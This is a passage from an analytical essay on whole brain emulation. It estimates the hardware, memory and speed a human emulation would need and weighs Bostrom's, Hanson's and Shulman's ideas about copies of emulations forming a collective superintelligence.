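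Those first models used no wiring data, so their scores don't show whether function can be predicted from structure. A useful test would compare forecasts made with and without the connectome of the same fish. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, that combines activity and structure from a single zebrafish and should make this test possible. On a smaller scale, Zanichelli and colleagues report that models constrained by wiring have accurately predicted activity in the circuit that holds a fish's eyes steady.

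A model can forecast brain activity well without being an emulation, and it might even score higher than a good emulation. If brain activity is chaotic, even a faithful copy will soon diverge from the original, whereas a statistical model can avoid large errors by predicting something close to the average. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want tests that also cover behaviour and responses to switching particular neurons on or off.

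### Digital twins

Many groups train a neural network on recordings of brain activity instead of modelling the wiring. People often call such a model a digital twin, though they use the term loosely, as Shiu did for Eon's fly. For the worm, Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 animals and could forecast activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that forecasting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

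The best-known mouse twin comes from a team led by Andreas Tolias, now at Stanford. In 2025, they published a network trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. It predicted how the neurons would respond to new films and to kinds of image absent from its training data. Human twins often rely on functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow and averages over many thousands of neurons at each point.

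These models are simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because their builders fit them to a brain's outputs and let training find any internal process that works. In a typical mouse twin, the modelled neurons are separate outputs of a shared network, so deleting one leaves the predictions for all the others unchanged, which would not happen in a mouse. In Shiu and colleagues' fly model, by contrast, silencing one neuron changes the activity of the neurons it connects to, and the team could check those changes in living flies.

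Tolias's team found that their network could predict the anatomical types of neurons in the MICrONS block of mouse cortex, although it was trained only on the neurons' activity. Twins could therefore help emulators fill in what a scan leaves out. But a twin of the visual cortex doesn't model the rest of the mouse, and recordings made while an animal watches films can't determine what it remembers or how it would learn. The same limits apply to a Stanford digital-twin project that made the news in November 2026, since it is also trained on recordings.

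### Where the field stands on Bostrom's ladder

Nobody has yet emulated the worm, the first animal in Bostrom's sequence. The BAAIWorm model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces one kind of behaviour. A 2023 proposal to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs would require thousands of hours of experiments. The fly and the larval zebrafish have more neurons than the worm but fewer than the next animal in the sequence, the honeybee, which has roughly a million.

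The fly models have nevertheless overtaken the worm models in some ways, which is unexpected given Bostrom's ordering. The worm may be a poor animal to start with, because it has few spiking neurons and much of its signalling happens outside its synapses. If so, the long difficulty of emulating it is weaker evidence against the feasibility of emulating larger animals than it first appears. The fly models' successes are also limited to short, innate reactions. Shiu and colleagues' model, which also serves as the brain of Eon's fly, has fixed synapses and can't learn, so a larger version of it couldn't learn either.

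The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon wants to go straight to the mouse and emulate all 70 million neurons of its brain within two years. Even Schons's optimistic estimate for the wiring diagram alone was about five years.

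## How much computing an emulation needs and how fast it could run

A model of a fruit fly's brain fits on a single modern graphics chip (GPU). The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and roughly three million times as many synapses. Computers that can hold a fairly simple model of the human brain already exist. Speed superintelligence requires running such a model thousands of times faster than a person thinks, which is much harder.

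### Computing needs by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needs of a human emulation by multiplying the number of parts a model must track by the operations each part needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. They also estimated when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run the model in real time. They extrapolated from supercomputers to get the earlier year in the table and from ordinary computers to get the later one. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

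| Level | Memory, petabytes | Operations per second | Affordable for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | 0.05 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 8 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 2048 to 2093 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 100,000 | 10²⁷ | 2052 to 2100 |
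| 9. Distribution of complexes | 1 million | 10³⁰ | 2063 to 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 310 billion | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

Most of the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Level 6 needs ten million times the processing power of level 4, and only biological research can narrow that range. The level 4 figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second seems to be ten times too low, because its inputs of 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second multiply to 10¹⁹. At the rates of progress Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, correcting the figure would delay the projected dates for level 4 by about four to six years.

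The slower forecast has been fairly accurate. It implied that a $1 billion project could afford 10¹⁸ operations a second from about 2023. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such machines typically cost $600 million. The faster forecast, in which $1 million would have bought 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019, was far too optimistic.

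An emulation also needs a body and surroundings, but simulating them takes much less computing than simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 100 trillion operations a second for a detailed body and several hundred trillion for a world convincing to all the senses. About ten of today's AI chips could run both.

### Two scenarios for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate how much computing two models need. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as Shiu and colleagues' fly model does, and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed one divides every neuron into five compartments and calculates the currents through the ion channels in each, using Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations. Its synapses also have short-term plasticity.

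Neither model includes long-term plasticity, neuromodulators or glia, so both would produce a frozen emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that running either model for a human brain would take a large cluster, but no larger than the largest AI data centres, such as xAI's Colossus with its original 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

The LessWrong memo from 2026 works through the detailed scenario, with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses:

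Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8.0 × 10⁴ = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Synapses account for 98 percent of the computation. An H100 can do 67 × 10¹² ordinary operations a second, so an emulation that needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would take roughly 209,000 chips. If the brain has 430 trillion synapses, the high estimate from Bostrom's old ratio, the emulation would take about two and a half times as many.

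H100s are often advertised with a speed about 15 times higher, but that figure is for tensor cores, circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Tensor cores suit AI models but don't help with a brain model, in which each neuron connects to a few thousand scattered others. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their scenarios with Colossus at its tensor-core speed of over 10²⁰ operations a second. 100,000 H100s can do only 6.7 × 10¹⁸ ordinary arithmetic operations a second, less than half of what the detailed scenario needs.

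Moving the data is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Each synapse takes up about 16 bytes, and the model reads every synapse 10,000 times a second, which comes to 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so the emulation would need nine million chips. Reusing data while it is already on the chip would reduce that number, and the memo's final estimate is 400,000 to a million chips.

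### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Nearly all of this work is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. A synapse updated 10,000 times a second has usually received no new spike since its last update. In an event-driven model, the computer updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. The synapse's variables decay along a known curve between spikes, so the computer can calculate their current values in one step instead of thousands.

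Each spike takes about 100 operations by the memo's count. At one spike a second, each synapse needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, or 800 times fewer. The neurons still need as many operations as before, because the voltages in their compartments keep changing between spikes. The total therefore falls by a factor of 44, from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

The actual saving would probably be smaller. When a neuron fires, the computer has to find about 2,000 synapses scattered through its memory, which GPUs do badly, and many of those synapses will be on other chips. The memo allows for a saving of 10 to 50 times. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that the advantage shrinks in large, busy networks, where keeping track of all the spikes adds its own computing load.

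### Why memory becomes the limit

Event-driven updating reduces how often the computer reads each synapse but not how many synapses it must store. Any of them might receive the next spike, so all 170 trillion have to stay in fast memory. At 16 bytes each, they need 2.7 petabytes. Simulating long-term plasticity roughly doubles this, because each synapse then needs variables that record its recent history. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes.

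In its main text, the memo gives a range of 3 to 5 petabytes and concludes that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. These figures don't match. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips and 5 petabytes would fill 62,500. An appendix, produced with help from Anthropic's Claude, gets to the lower numbers by pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses:

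| Case in the memo's appendix | Memory | Chips by division | Chips in the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | 40,000 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 |

Pruning might work, since the strongest synapses probably do most of the signalling. But according to the appendix, nobody has validated pruning in a biologically detailed brain model. Weak synapses may also matter for learning, because they have the most room to grow.

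The lower precision is risky for learning too. A 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, so a very small increase in a synapse's strength can be rounded away. The emulation might then never learn anything that requires many small changes. Keeping the plasticity variables at full precision raises the total to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 H100s. For a detailed emulation that can learn, 40,000 to 60,000 H100s is therefore a safer estimate than 10,000 to 40,000.

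A real simulation supports the higher range. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes running a network with 2.59 trillion individually stored synapses on 1,024 GPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would need about 67,000 GPUs, even without plasticity. The team could have fit somewhat more synapses on each GPU, but probably not several times more.

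Some existing machines are already large enough on paper. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which would hold the detailed model with plasticity, and its processing speed is close to what an event-driven version needs. It is less clear whether any software could use the machine efficiently enough.

### The largest runs so far

Several groups have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an early simulation in which IBM's Compass software ran 65 billion very simple neurons on a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer. A Japanese team later simulated a cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain, with 68 billion neurons. Lu and colleagues reached the full 86 billion in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, final version 2024). The newest and largest run, described in *CerebroSim* by Feng,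 Lyu and colleagues (2026), doubled the number of synapses to 100 trillion on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Simple spiking units | Blue Gene/Q | 388 times slower than real time |
| Cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 82,944 nodes of the K computer | 578 times slower |
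| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Not given relative to real time |

The LessWrong memo gives the speed of Lu and colleagues' run as about 1/120 of real time. That is the slow end of the range, with neurons firing about 30 times a second. At 7 times a second, which is closer to the rate in a real brain, the speed was 1/65 of real time.

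None of these models emulates a particular person's brain. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks, used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each block contained and how strongly the blocks were connected, and then wired individual neurons at random to match those estimates. They left out plasticity, so that the synapses never change, because biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain.

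Random wiring also saves memory, because CerebroSim can recalculate a neuron's connections from a random seed whenever the neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on less than 1 percent of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. Golosio and colleagues note that the software behind Lu and colleagues' run doesn't store individual synapses either. Recalculating connections this way wouldn't work for a scanned brain, because no seed would reproduce a particular person's wiring, and the computer would have to store every change the emulation learned.

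CerebroSim's low efficiency is another reason to be cautious about operation counts. It sustained 24 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 1 percent of its nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸. Simulations of spiking networks spend much of their time fetching scattered data and passing small messages. The average message in Feng and colleagues' run was 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes.

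Simulating neurons in more detail greatly reduces how many a computer can handle. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex that used 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer to model 9 million biologically detailed neurons. The human brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons.

### What speed superintelligence would require

Bostrom describes an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed that could read a book in seconds and write a thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic for the thesis is right, since four hours at that speed is about four and a half years of thinking. In his more extreme example, an emulation running at a million times human speed does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

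The examples only work for tasks that consist almost entirely of thinking. At 10,000 times human speed, an experiment that takes one day would feel like 27 years of waiting. An emulation might finish a thesis in pure mathematics by the evening, but not one in cell biology that depends on experiments. The second example also requires an emulation to stay sane and productive for a thousand years of experience, which no human mind has done.

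The speed of light also limits how fast an emulation could run. Detailed brain models usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. At 10,000 times real time, the computer has 10 nanoseconds to complete each step, during which light travels three metres. Fifty thousand H100s would draw around 35 megawatts, and nobody could power and cool them in a space three metres across. At a million times real time, light travels three centimetres per step, about the width of one large chip.

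Signals in the brain are slow too, which loosens this limit. A spike can take many milliseconds to reach a distant region, so the message doesn't have to reach the chip that models that region by the next step. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message was due about 76 steps after it was sent. If each step represents 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation running at 10,000 times real time would have 760 nanoseconds to deliver that message, enough for light to travel 228 metres. Neurons with very short delays between them would still have to be on the same chip or neighbouring ones.

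The speed of light therefore doesn't rule out a 10,000-fold speed-up, but existing networks are too slow for it. A single hop between nodes on LineShine takes about 1,070 nanoseconds, so the average message would arrive late. At 1,000 times real time, the average message would have time for about seven hops.

### The estimate of five times real time

On current hardware, arithmetic limits an emulation's speed long before the speed of light does. The memo assumes 20,000 H100s, with 4.3 million neurons on each chip. Updating all their compartments once takes a chip about 11 microseconds. At five times real time, each simulation step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for processing spikes and communicating with other chips. At ten times, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the compartments. The memo concludes that an emulation could run at up to about five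 times human speed.

Another reason Bostrom's comparison between neurons and microprocessors is a poor guide to speed is that each chip has to divide its cycles among millions of neurons.

The limit of five comes from using 20,000 chips, a number based partly on the memo's assumption that builders could prune the synapses. With 60,000 chips, each would have a third as many neurons and could update them in about 4 microseconds, so ten times real time would look feasible, and perhaps somewhat more. The memo's objection is that extra chips make each emulation more expensive. That is true, but an owner who wanted one very fast mind might pay for them.

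These calculations also assume that the chips do arithmetic at their full speed. CerebroSim reached about 1 percent of its machine's peak speed, and Lu and colleagues' much simpler model ran 65 times slower than real time. Programmers would have to make that model run 325 times faster, with far more detailed neurons, to reach five times real time. Five times is a reasonable estimate of what excellent software might achieve on current chips, but nobody has come close to demonstrating it at human scale.

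Sandberg and Bostrom were also cautious about speed in 2008. They thought that even early emulations would probably run close to real time, and that computing costs would limit how long people could run them.

### Raising the limit

Special-purpose hardware has already made simulations of small networks much faster. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to speed up one standard model of the roughly 100,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex. In 2014, simulating one second of the model's activity took several minutes. Now a single consumer GPU runs it at almost 4 times real-time speed, and a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips called FPGAs runs it at 20 times real-time speed.

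BrainScaleS, developed in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits that physically behave like neurons, and it has run small networks about a thousand times faster than biology. Each neuron has its own circuit, so neurons don't have to take turns on a shared processor. The system is probably the best evidence that speedups in the thousands are possible. But a human brain would need hundreds of thousands of times as many neurons as the cortical model Senk and colleagues discuss, and communication within a machine gets harder as the machine grows.

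Faster general-purpose chips would help less than their advertised speeds suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. If those trends continued, processing speed would increase a thousandfold in about 13 years, but bandwidth between chips would take about 40 years to increase as much.

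Simpler neurons would help much more. In the detailed scenario, each neuron needs about 3,450 operations per millisecond. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can need as few as 4 to 40, by Zanichelli and colleagues' figures. Arithmetic would then no longer limit the speed to five or ten times real time. Communication would become the main obstacle, because at 100 times real time each step lasts only one microsecond, about as long as one message between nodes takes. Builders who exploited the brain's own delays might go faster. But such simple neurons leave out whatever real neurons compute in their dendrites, which may be important.

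Distillation is a more radical option. Builders would train an ordinary artificial neural network to reproduce what the emulation does, as a whole or region by region, and run that network instead. Such networks consist mostly of dense matrix multiplication, so they could use the tensor cores that a spiking model leaves idle.

Distillation could save a great deal of computing. In 2020, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks, and the tensor cores of a single H100 supply roughly that many. If distillation got anywhere near this figure, speed-ups in the hundreds or thousands might become affordable. But Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing is required doesn't show how to find a program that efficient.

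The training data would also be a problem. Distillation might be fairly quick if the network could learn from the spikes in each region, but the network would get far less information per hour if it could learn only from what the emulation says and does. The memo's author thinks builders could probably distil the next few seconds of someone's behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about distilling changes in memories and beliefs over months or years. Training the network on such changes might require emulations that live through those years first. An emulation running at five times real time would take 73 days to live through each year, and running more copies in parallel wouldn't shorten that.

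A distilled network would be a simulation rather than an emulation, which doesn't matter if it can do the same intellectual work. But long-term learning is the ability that distillation seems least likely to preserve, and a very fast mind needs it most. A mind that writes a thesis in an afternoon has to learn for more than four subjective years, with almost no chance for anyone outside to notice a mistake.

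A speed-up of five or ten times is still useful. An emulation that ran at five times human speed and slept for a third of the time would have 560 waking hours a week, equal to the working hours of 14 full-time employees. But Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence requires a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, and ten times is only one. Unless builders find much faster hardware or a much simpler model that still works, they would have to get most of any superhuman performance from running many emulations at once.

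## Many copies as a collective superintelligence

A group can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. For example, thousands of engineers designed the space shuttle by each working on a small part. Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system that, as a whole, far outperforms any existing mind or organisation, so every member can have ordinary human ability.

Groups do best on problems whose parts can be worked on at the same time and checked separately, and worse when every part depends on all the others. Bostrom's example of the second kind is writing *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust did alone and which any number of mediocre novelists would probably have failed to do together. He accepts that a loose group of human-level minds might never solve some problems that a quality superintelligence could, unless the group first made itself smarter.

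### MegaEarth

Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, which has our technology for communicating and coordinating but a million times our population. He supposes that a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre appears at least once in every ten billion people. Earth had about seven billion people when he wrote, so the number of such geniuses alive on MegaEarth would be:

7 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 700,000

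MegaEarth would also have enormous numbers of slightly less talented people. Its science would advance so quickly that Bostrom counts its civilisation as a collective superintelligence.

He calls MegaEarth loosely integrated because its inhabitants are separate people who talk, write and trade much as we do. In a tightly integrated collective, the members would work together so closely that they began to form a single mind, and the collective might eventually become a quality superintelligence. Copies of an emulation would start out loosely integrated. They would have to spend time telling one another things, and they would need further technology to join their minds directly.

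A million Earths is clearly enough, but the example doesn't show the minimum population needed. Bostrom says that a 50 percent increase in world population would fall far short. He adds that the population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. He thinks this growth alone brings modern humanity close to superintelligence by the standards of that time. A group that differed from present humanity only in size might therefore need to be something like a thousand times larger. Better organisation or more talented members would reduce the number needed.

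### What copying adds

A human population grows slowly, and each new person needs about two decades of care and schooling before doing skilled work. A copy of an emulated chip designer could start designing chips immediately. A company that needed 500 designers as good as its best emulated one could copy that designer 500 times, provided it had the hardware.

Copying might also reduce conflict. Human organisations waste much of their effort because their members want different things. Managers have to monitor staff, and departments fight over budgets. Bostrom argues that a copy clan, a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid these problems.

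Copying a person doesn't guarantee a common goal. If the original mainly wants to be comfortable and admired, two copies would have the same desires, but each would want the comfort and admiration for itself, which would make them rivals. Copies of someone who mainly wants to cure malaria could all work towards the same result. A company that wanted a clan of copies would have to consider people's motives as well as their skills when choosing whom to scan.

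### Hanson's clans, teams and short-lived copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson uses standard economics to work out what a society of emulations, or "ems", might look like. Employers would copy the most productive people, so he expects most emulations to descend from fewer than a thousand humans. All the copies of one person would form a clan. Members would know one another's strengths and weaknesses unusually well, and the clan would have a reputation to protect, so it could vouch for its members and help them financially.

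Most work would happen in teams that combine members of different clans. If a team worked well, its employer could copy the whole team, including its members' working relationships, and give the copies another project. Such a team seems a better basis for collective superintelligence than a single clan, because its members bring different skills.

Hanson also expects many copies to exist only briefly. An emulated lawyer with four contracts to review could make four copies of herself, one for each contract. After a few hours, each copy would report back and then either end or retire to a much slower speed, where it would cost little to run. The original lawyer would get the reports but wouldn't remember reading the contracts.

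Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that Hanson is too optimistic about ordinary humans, whom he expects to live on investment income. It also points out that a few large bombs could destroy nearly all the emulations, since Hanson expects them to live in a few giant cities.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony.

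The basic advantage comes from saving copies at their best. People think much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that state, delete it when it finished, and give the hardware to a fresh copy. For a longer job, one copy could learn the background first, and the employer could then save that copy and reuse it for the remaining subtasks. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

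He expects larger gains from experiments in education. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers, delete the rest and repeat. Its members would accept deletion, whereas a person who wanted to go on living would try to escape.

Shulman then argues that market competition would spread this behaviour. Owners would make more copies as long as an emulation earned more than its hardware cost, which would push wages down until they barely covered the hardware. Even a modest gain in productivity would then let one lineage outbid the others for computing power, and emulations that insisted on surviving would be priced out. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to predominate unless some form of global governance can control the competition.

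The argument requires people who would agree to their copies' deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. This is weak evidence that people would accept deletion, because the person who steps out of the teletransporter has lost no memories, while a deleted copy loses everything since it branched off. But the loss is small for a copy that has existed for an hour, and Hanson has compared it to waking up with no memory of the night before. Selection could also fill an entire workforce with copies of one willing person, so a shortage of volunteers is probably not the argument's weak point.

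The cost of running emulations is a more serious problem. At about $2 an hour for an H100, an emulation that needs 20,000 of them costs $40,000 an hour. If it runs at five times human speed, each hour it experiences costs $8,000. Very few jobs pay that much, so owners would have little reason to run many copies. The cost would have to fall about 40-fold before emulations could compete with professionals who charge $200 an hour.

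### Do copies keep the same goals?

Copies start to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. If one copy runs a factory for a year while another investigates the factory's accidents, they could easily end up disagreeing about how much to spend on safety.

Shulman proposes replacing copies before they can diverge. The owners would test one saved state exhaustively, including in staged situations, until they trusted its motives. Each copy would then work for a limited time before a fresh copy of the same state replaced it. He suggests that a government could staff an army or a police force this way to keep its values from drifting. The same method could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

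Replacing a copy also destroys what it has learned. This matters little for reviewing contracts, but research depends on what the researchers worked out the week before. A laboratory could save its copies after each advance, but it would also save any change in their values and would have to test them again. On longer projects, owners would have to give up more experience to keep their copies predictable.

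Nobody knows how quickly copies of an emulation would drift apart. Adults' values usually change slowly, so copies that separated a month ago would probably still agree about most things, and human organisations function with far less agreement than that. Drift seems manageable in a project that lasts a few subjective years, but a clan that ran for subjective centuries could have serious conflicts.

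### Shared blind spots

Copies of one person also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n people estimate a quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0, and averaging the estimates of 100 people reduces the variance to a hundredth. If ρ is 0.5, averaging any number of estimates reduces the variance by at most half, which two people with unrelated errors would achieve. A million copies with highly correlated errors could therefore have worse judgement than a small committee of different people.

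Nobody can measure ρ for copies of a person, but psychologists have asked the same person the same question twice. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging in a second person's guess. When the guesses were three weeks apart, the benefit rose to about a third as much. New copies might do a little better than a tenth, because a person who guesses again immediately remembers the first answer, whereas a copy wouldn't know the others' answers. Even so, a second guess from a copy would improve accuracy much less than one from another person.

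Shared blind spots do little harm when each copy has a separate, well-defined task and an outside test can show whether it succeeded, but they do more when the copies check one another's reasoning or decide which problems are worth working on. Bostrom says collectives are especially good at tasks that require many different perspectives and skills. A single clan could acquire different skills by training its copies in different fields, but would have trouble acquiring different perspectives.

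Copies that lived different lives would share fewer blind spots, but their experiences would probably give them different goals too. Restarting them all from one saved state would restore both the common goals and the common blind spots. Bostrom mentions scanning more people with different talents, which is probably the better solution, though each person would need a separate and very expensive scan. Mixed teams like Hanson's would also have some of the disagreements that copying was supposed to prevent.

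Bostrom also warns that a collective superintelligence might not be wise. It could be excellent at running businesses and inventing technology and still ignore a danger that eventually destroyed it. If the person whose brain was copied to make a clan tended to dismiss such dangers, probably nobody in the clan would object.

### How many emulations could existing hardware run?

If one emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, 40 million H100-equivalents would run 2,000 emulations. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected growth from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and 40 million is a little below its path for the end of 2026.

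More recent estimates give similar totals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 16 million were running. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If that rate held for all of 2026, about 52 million would have been sold and 42 million would be running by the end of the year.

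| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Emulations at 20,000 each | Emulations at 60,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by end of 2025 | 20 million | 1,000 | 330 |
| Original assumption for end of 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 670 |
| Running by end of 2026 | 42 million | 2,100 | 700 |
| Sold by end of 2026 | 52 million | 2,600 | 870 |

The last column uses the upper end of the safer estimate for a detailed emulation that can learn. All the totals are rough, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives uncertainty ranges that mostly span a factor of about two, and because it defines an H100-equivalent by arithmetic speed, whereas an emulation is limited mainly by memory. For example, Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and Google's TPU v6e is nearly as fast as an H100 but has only 32 gigabytes.

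Even 2,600 emulations would require every AI chip in the world. One percent of the chips would run 26.

Running at five times human speed, with time for sleep, 2,600 emulations would each work the hours of 14 full-time employees, or about 36,000 employees in total. UNESCO counted roughly 9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, so the emulations would add about 0.4 percent to humanity's research hours. They would also fall short of Google DeepMind's marker for superintelligence, which requires at least 100,000 years of expert labour in one year.

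Shulman's methods could narrow the gap. Short-lived copies don't need sleep, so each emulation's share of the hardware could do the work of 21 employees. If working at their peak also doubled the copies' productivity, the total would equal about 110,000 employees, just above the DeepMind marker. But these gains apply only to work that copies can do in short pieces, and his educational experiments with millions of copies would need far more hardware than exists.

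Counting hours may also undervalue exceptional people. Bostrom estimates that Earth has on average less than one living scientist of Einstein's calibre. If such a person agreed to a fatal brain scan, 2,600 fast copies might well outdo the rest of theoretical physics. Even this best case for a small collective wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition, because the copies would be too few to cover many general fields and would tend to overlook the same ideas.

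### What fall in cost would be enough?

The table below shows how far the hardware needed to run an emulation would have to fall for the world's 52 million H100-equivalents to supply a given amount of labour, if emulations still run at five times human speed and sleep for a third of the time.

| Target | Full-time workers | Fall in cost | Years at the trend for arithmetic | Years at the trend for memory |
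|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's marker, at its lowest | 100,000 | 3-fold | 3 | 8 |
| All the world's researchers | 9 million | 250-fold | 14 | 42 |
| Ten times as many | 90 million | 2,500-fold | 20 | 59 |
| A thousand times as many | 9 billion | 250,000-fold | 31 | 94 |

The trend for arithmetic comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year. The trend for memory is a much rougher estimate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has 18 times the memory, so memory per dollar has grown only about 14 percent a year. Because a detailed emulation mostly needs memory, the longer times are probably more realistic unless programmers find a way to store synapses more compactly.

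A 250-fold fall would only match humanity's existing research labour. "Vastly" outperforming it would presumably take at least ten times as much labour, and so a 2,500-fold fall, and Bostrom's comparison with the Pleistocene suggests that even this could be too little. Every fall in the table would have to be 100 times larger if owners used 1 percent of the world's chips instead of all of them, or three times larger if an emulation needed 60,000 chips.

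Buying more chips would also help. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock kept growing at that rate, it would be 2,500 times larger in under nine years. But Epoch AI reports that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and expects that growth could continue at the recent pace only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

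Successful distillation would change the conclusion much sooner. If a distilled emulation needed only as much computing as Carlsmith estimated for the brain, it could run in real time on about one H100. Existing chips could then run some 52 million emulations. If they slept a third of the time, they would do the work of about 146 million full-time employees, or 16 times the number of researchers in the world. A group of that size, copied from a varied set of very able people, could plausibly be called a collective superintelligence.

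## The objection that emulated minds would still communicate like humans

Fifty million emulated researchers would still have to tell one another what they had found. If they did it as people do, by talking, writing and sitting in meetings, they might resemble a huge company more than a superintelligence. Step by step, the objection runs:

1. Communication limits how intelligent a group can be. Members spend time informing one another, and some of the information gets lost on the way.
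2. Emulations would have human language, human attention and human social habits, because a faithful copy of a brain includes them.
3. Each brain encodes ideas in its own way, so one emulation could not pass a thought straight to another. It would have to put the thought into words.
4. Many emulations would therefore amount to a large human organisation, with the limits of one.

No well-known writer seems to have made this case against emulations in particular. *Living Together* (2017) comes close with a general comparison of people and computers. It divides how fast something computes by how fast it communicates, and calls the result the embodiment factor. A computer that does 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second has a factor of 10. For a human, the paper's guess of 10¹⁸ operations and about 100 bits a second gives a factor of 10¹⁶, which means people can share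 only a tiny fraction of what they compute.

Comparing how much people communicate with how much their brains compute overstates the problem, since much of that computation goes into tasks like vision and balance, and colleagues don't need to know its details. But an emulation would still have roughly the human ratio of communication to computation, even though it ran on a computer.

### How much of this Bostrom accepts

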